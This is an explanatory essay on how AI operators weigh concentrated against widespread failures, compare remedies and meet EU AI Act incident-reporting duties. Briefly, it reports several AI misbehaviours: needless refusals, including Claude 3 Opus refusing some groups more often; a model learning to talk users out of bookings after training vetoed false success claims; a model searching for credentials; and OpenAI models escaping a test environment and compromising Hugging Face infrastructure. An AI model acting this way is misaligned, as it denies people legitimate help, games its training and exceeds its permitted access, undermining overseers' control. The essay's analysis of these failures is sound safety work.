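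Others also disagree about causes. *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) argues that misinformation is common enough to matter under reasonably inclusive definitions and that it affects important beliefs and behaviour. *Misinformation is a symptom* (Altay and Mercier, 2026) replies that people's willingness to believe it reflects deeper problems, such as polarisation and mistrust. *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay, van der Linden and colleagues, 2026) answers that misinformation and these problems influence each other.

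An AI operator can learn from Allen's study that the place where a harm is most concentrated may not be where most of it occurs. Suppose the assistant gives slightly misleading answers in 5% of its conversations, and each answer does a hundredth as much harm as a failure in the rare tool. Together, those 500,000 answers would do five times as much harm as the tool's failures, so an operator who always fixed rare failures first would start with the smaller harm.

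Small groups may still deserve some extra weight. Someone who uses the rare tool faces a failure rate 500 times that of everyone else, and many people would consider this unfair even if the total harm were modest. Small groups also bring in little revenue, so a company has less commercial reason to help them. Suppose the same budget could prevent 300 failures in a badly served language or 500 across all users. An operator who counts every failure equally would prevent the 500, but would switch to the 300 if failures in the badly served language counted double. Data cannot determine the right weight, so it is best to choose it before anyone knows which projects will benefit.

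### Noise, side effects and choice

Many alarming first results in small groups are noise, so it makes sense to delay permanent changes, such as retraining, until the fresh test in step 1 is complete. Because that test takes little effort, the chance that a result is noise is a poor reason to ignore a group altogether.

A more serious objection is that protecting a few people can make the product worse for many. Suppose a general increase in caution stopped all 1,000 of the tool's failures but caused needless refusals in 0.1% of all conversations. That would be 10,000 needless refusals a week, or ten for each failure prevented. If the operator applied the same caution only to conversations that use the tool, there would be about 20 needless refusals a week. The objection is therefore much stronger against broad remedies than against narrow ones.

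It is harder to design a narrow remedy for a group of people than for conversations that involve a particular tool. An assistant that guesses who is vulnerable will sometimes treat a capable adult as fragile. It may also refuse another small group more often, as Claude 3 Opus did with less educated foreigners. An operator who adds a safeguard should also measure how often it causes needless refusals in each group.

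The people most exposed to a harm may have looked for it. Budak and colleagues report that only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and that 41% of views of far-right videos came from links on other sites. Viewers of extremist channels were also more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand. If adults choose such content, a platform has less reason to protect them from it.

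But their choice can hurt other people, and Budak and colleagues cite worrying evidence that links social media to hate crimes. Some people are also in no condition to choose well. A person with mania who asks a chatbot to confirm a grandiose plan wants agreement, which may be what harms them. The objection is strongest when an informed adult accepts a risk only to themselves, and a warning may be enough in that case. It doesn't apply to software faults, since nobody seeks out a bug that makes Claude forget its reasoning.

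### Comparing the remedies

The table applies five remedies to the rare tool. The figures are invented, apart from those that follow from the example itself.

| Remedy | Weekly effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the tool | Prevents 1,000 failures, loses 19,000 good uses | People may do the task in a riskier way |
| Route the tool's conversations to a safer model | Prevents 800 failures, if that model fails 1% of the time | Slower or more expensive answers |
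| Roll back the whole assistant | Prevents about 1,000 failures, but brings back about as many if the old version failed twice as often elsewhere | Undoes improvements for everyone |
| Retrain the model | Prevents nothing until it is ready, so a six-week wait means 6,000 failures | May cause new failures |
| Add the case to permanent tests | Prevents nothing now, but can stop a later version from bringing the fault back | Covers only failures somebody has found |

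The operator should compare each remedy with the next best one as well as with doing nothing. Compared with doing nothing, withdrawing the tool loses 19 good uses per failure prevented, which looks reasonable. But once the operator can route conversations to a safer model, withdrawing the tool prevents only 200 more failures than routing does and loses 19,800 more good uses, or 99 per additional failure prevented. The operator should then withdraw it only if a failure is at least about 100 times as bad as going without the tool once.

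A rollback is most useful soon after a bad release, when few improvements depend on the new version. It can't fix a failure that the old version also had. Retraining makes more sense for scattered failures, or when the model itself has learned something harmful that would affect every tool.

Permanent tests should accompany any of the other four. A test that repeats only the original example is weak, because a developer could fix that example and leave similar cases broken. A test based on ChatGPT's row-deleting macro, for example, should also cover deleting columns, sheets and files. Hiding some of the cases from the developer gives a fairer check of whether the fix works more generally.

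### Whether a narrow fix holds

There is little direct evidence on how often a narrow fix merely moves a failure elsewhere. The clearest case is Parler, a social media site popular with the far right that went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Budak and colleagues cite research that found the shutdown had no discernible effect on overall consumption of fringe content, because users switched to similar sites.

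Changing a system for everyone can also reduce one problem while making another worse. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, researchers replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users saw less content from politically like-minded sources but more from untrustworthy ones, and their political attitudes didn't measurably change over three months.

When AI training reduces some failures, others can increase. When Williams and colleagues vetoed false claims of success in their booking experiment, the model learned to talk users out of booking. GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags overall than its predecessor in OpenAI's simulated tasks, but more for searching for credentials. By contrast, nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that other failures appeared after engineers repaired its routing and memory bugs.

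These few cases suggest that a fix is more likely to last when the cause is an ordinary software fault than when people still want the same result, or training still rewards it, and there is another way to get it. Parler's users still wanted the content, and training still rewarded the booking model for keeping users happy.

An operator can test for this by withdrawing the tool from a random half of its users and counting failures across all of their conversations. Suppose each half would normally use the tool in 10,000 conversations a week. The half that keeps it has 500 failures. In the other half, people try the same task without the tool in 5,000 conversations, and 100 of those go wrong. Withdrawal therefore prevents 80% of the failures, even though the tool's own failures drop to zero.

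### What the law requires operators to report

An operator may have to tell a regulator about a failure whatever its place on the list of repairs. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its definition of a "serious incident", however, depends on the outcome. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

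- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition has no minimum frequency, so a failure that causes one death in ten million conversations could qualify, while 10,000 clumsy answers would not. A failure that affects a small group could also qualify if it breaches that group's rights, for example by unlawfully rejecting job applicants of one ethnicity.

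Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents. They normally have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, or 10 days if someone has died. They have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The deadline for widespread infringements is the only one that depends on how far a problem has spread.

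As of December 2026, this duty has little practical effect. Article 73 began to apply on August 2, 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to uses such as hiring until December 2, 2027, or to AI in regulated products such as machinery until August 2, 2028.

A separate duty already covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act considers to pose "systemic risk". Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24.

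One of the incidents behind this scrutiny happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed in response.

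Under the reporting rules in Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A hurried rollback or retraining could destroy evidence of those causes, so an operator should first save the faulty version, its settings and the relevant logs. Engineers will also need these to build the permanent tests.
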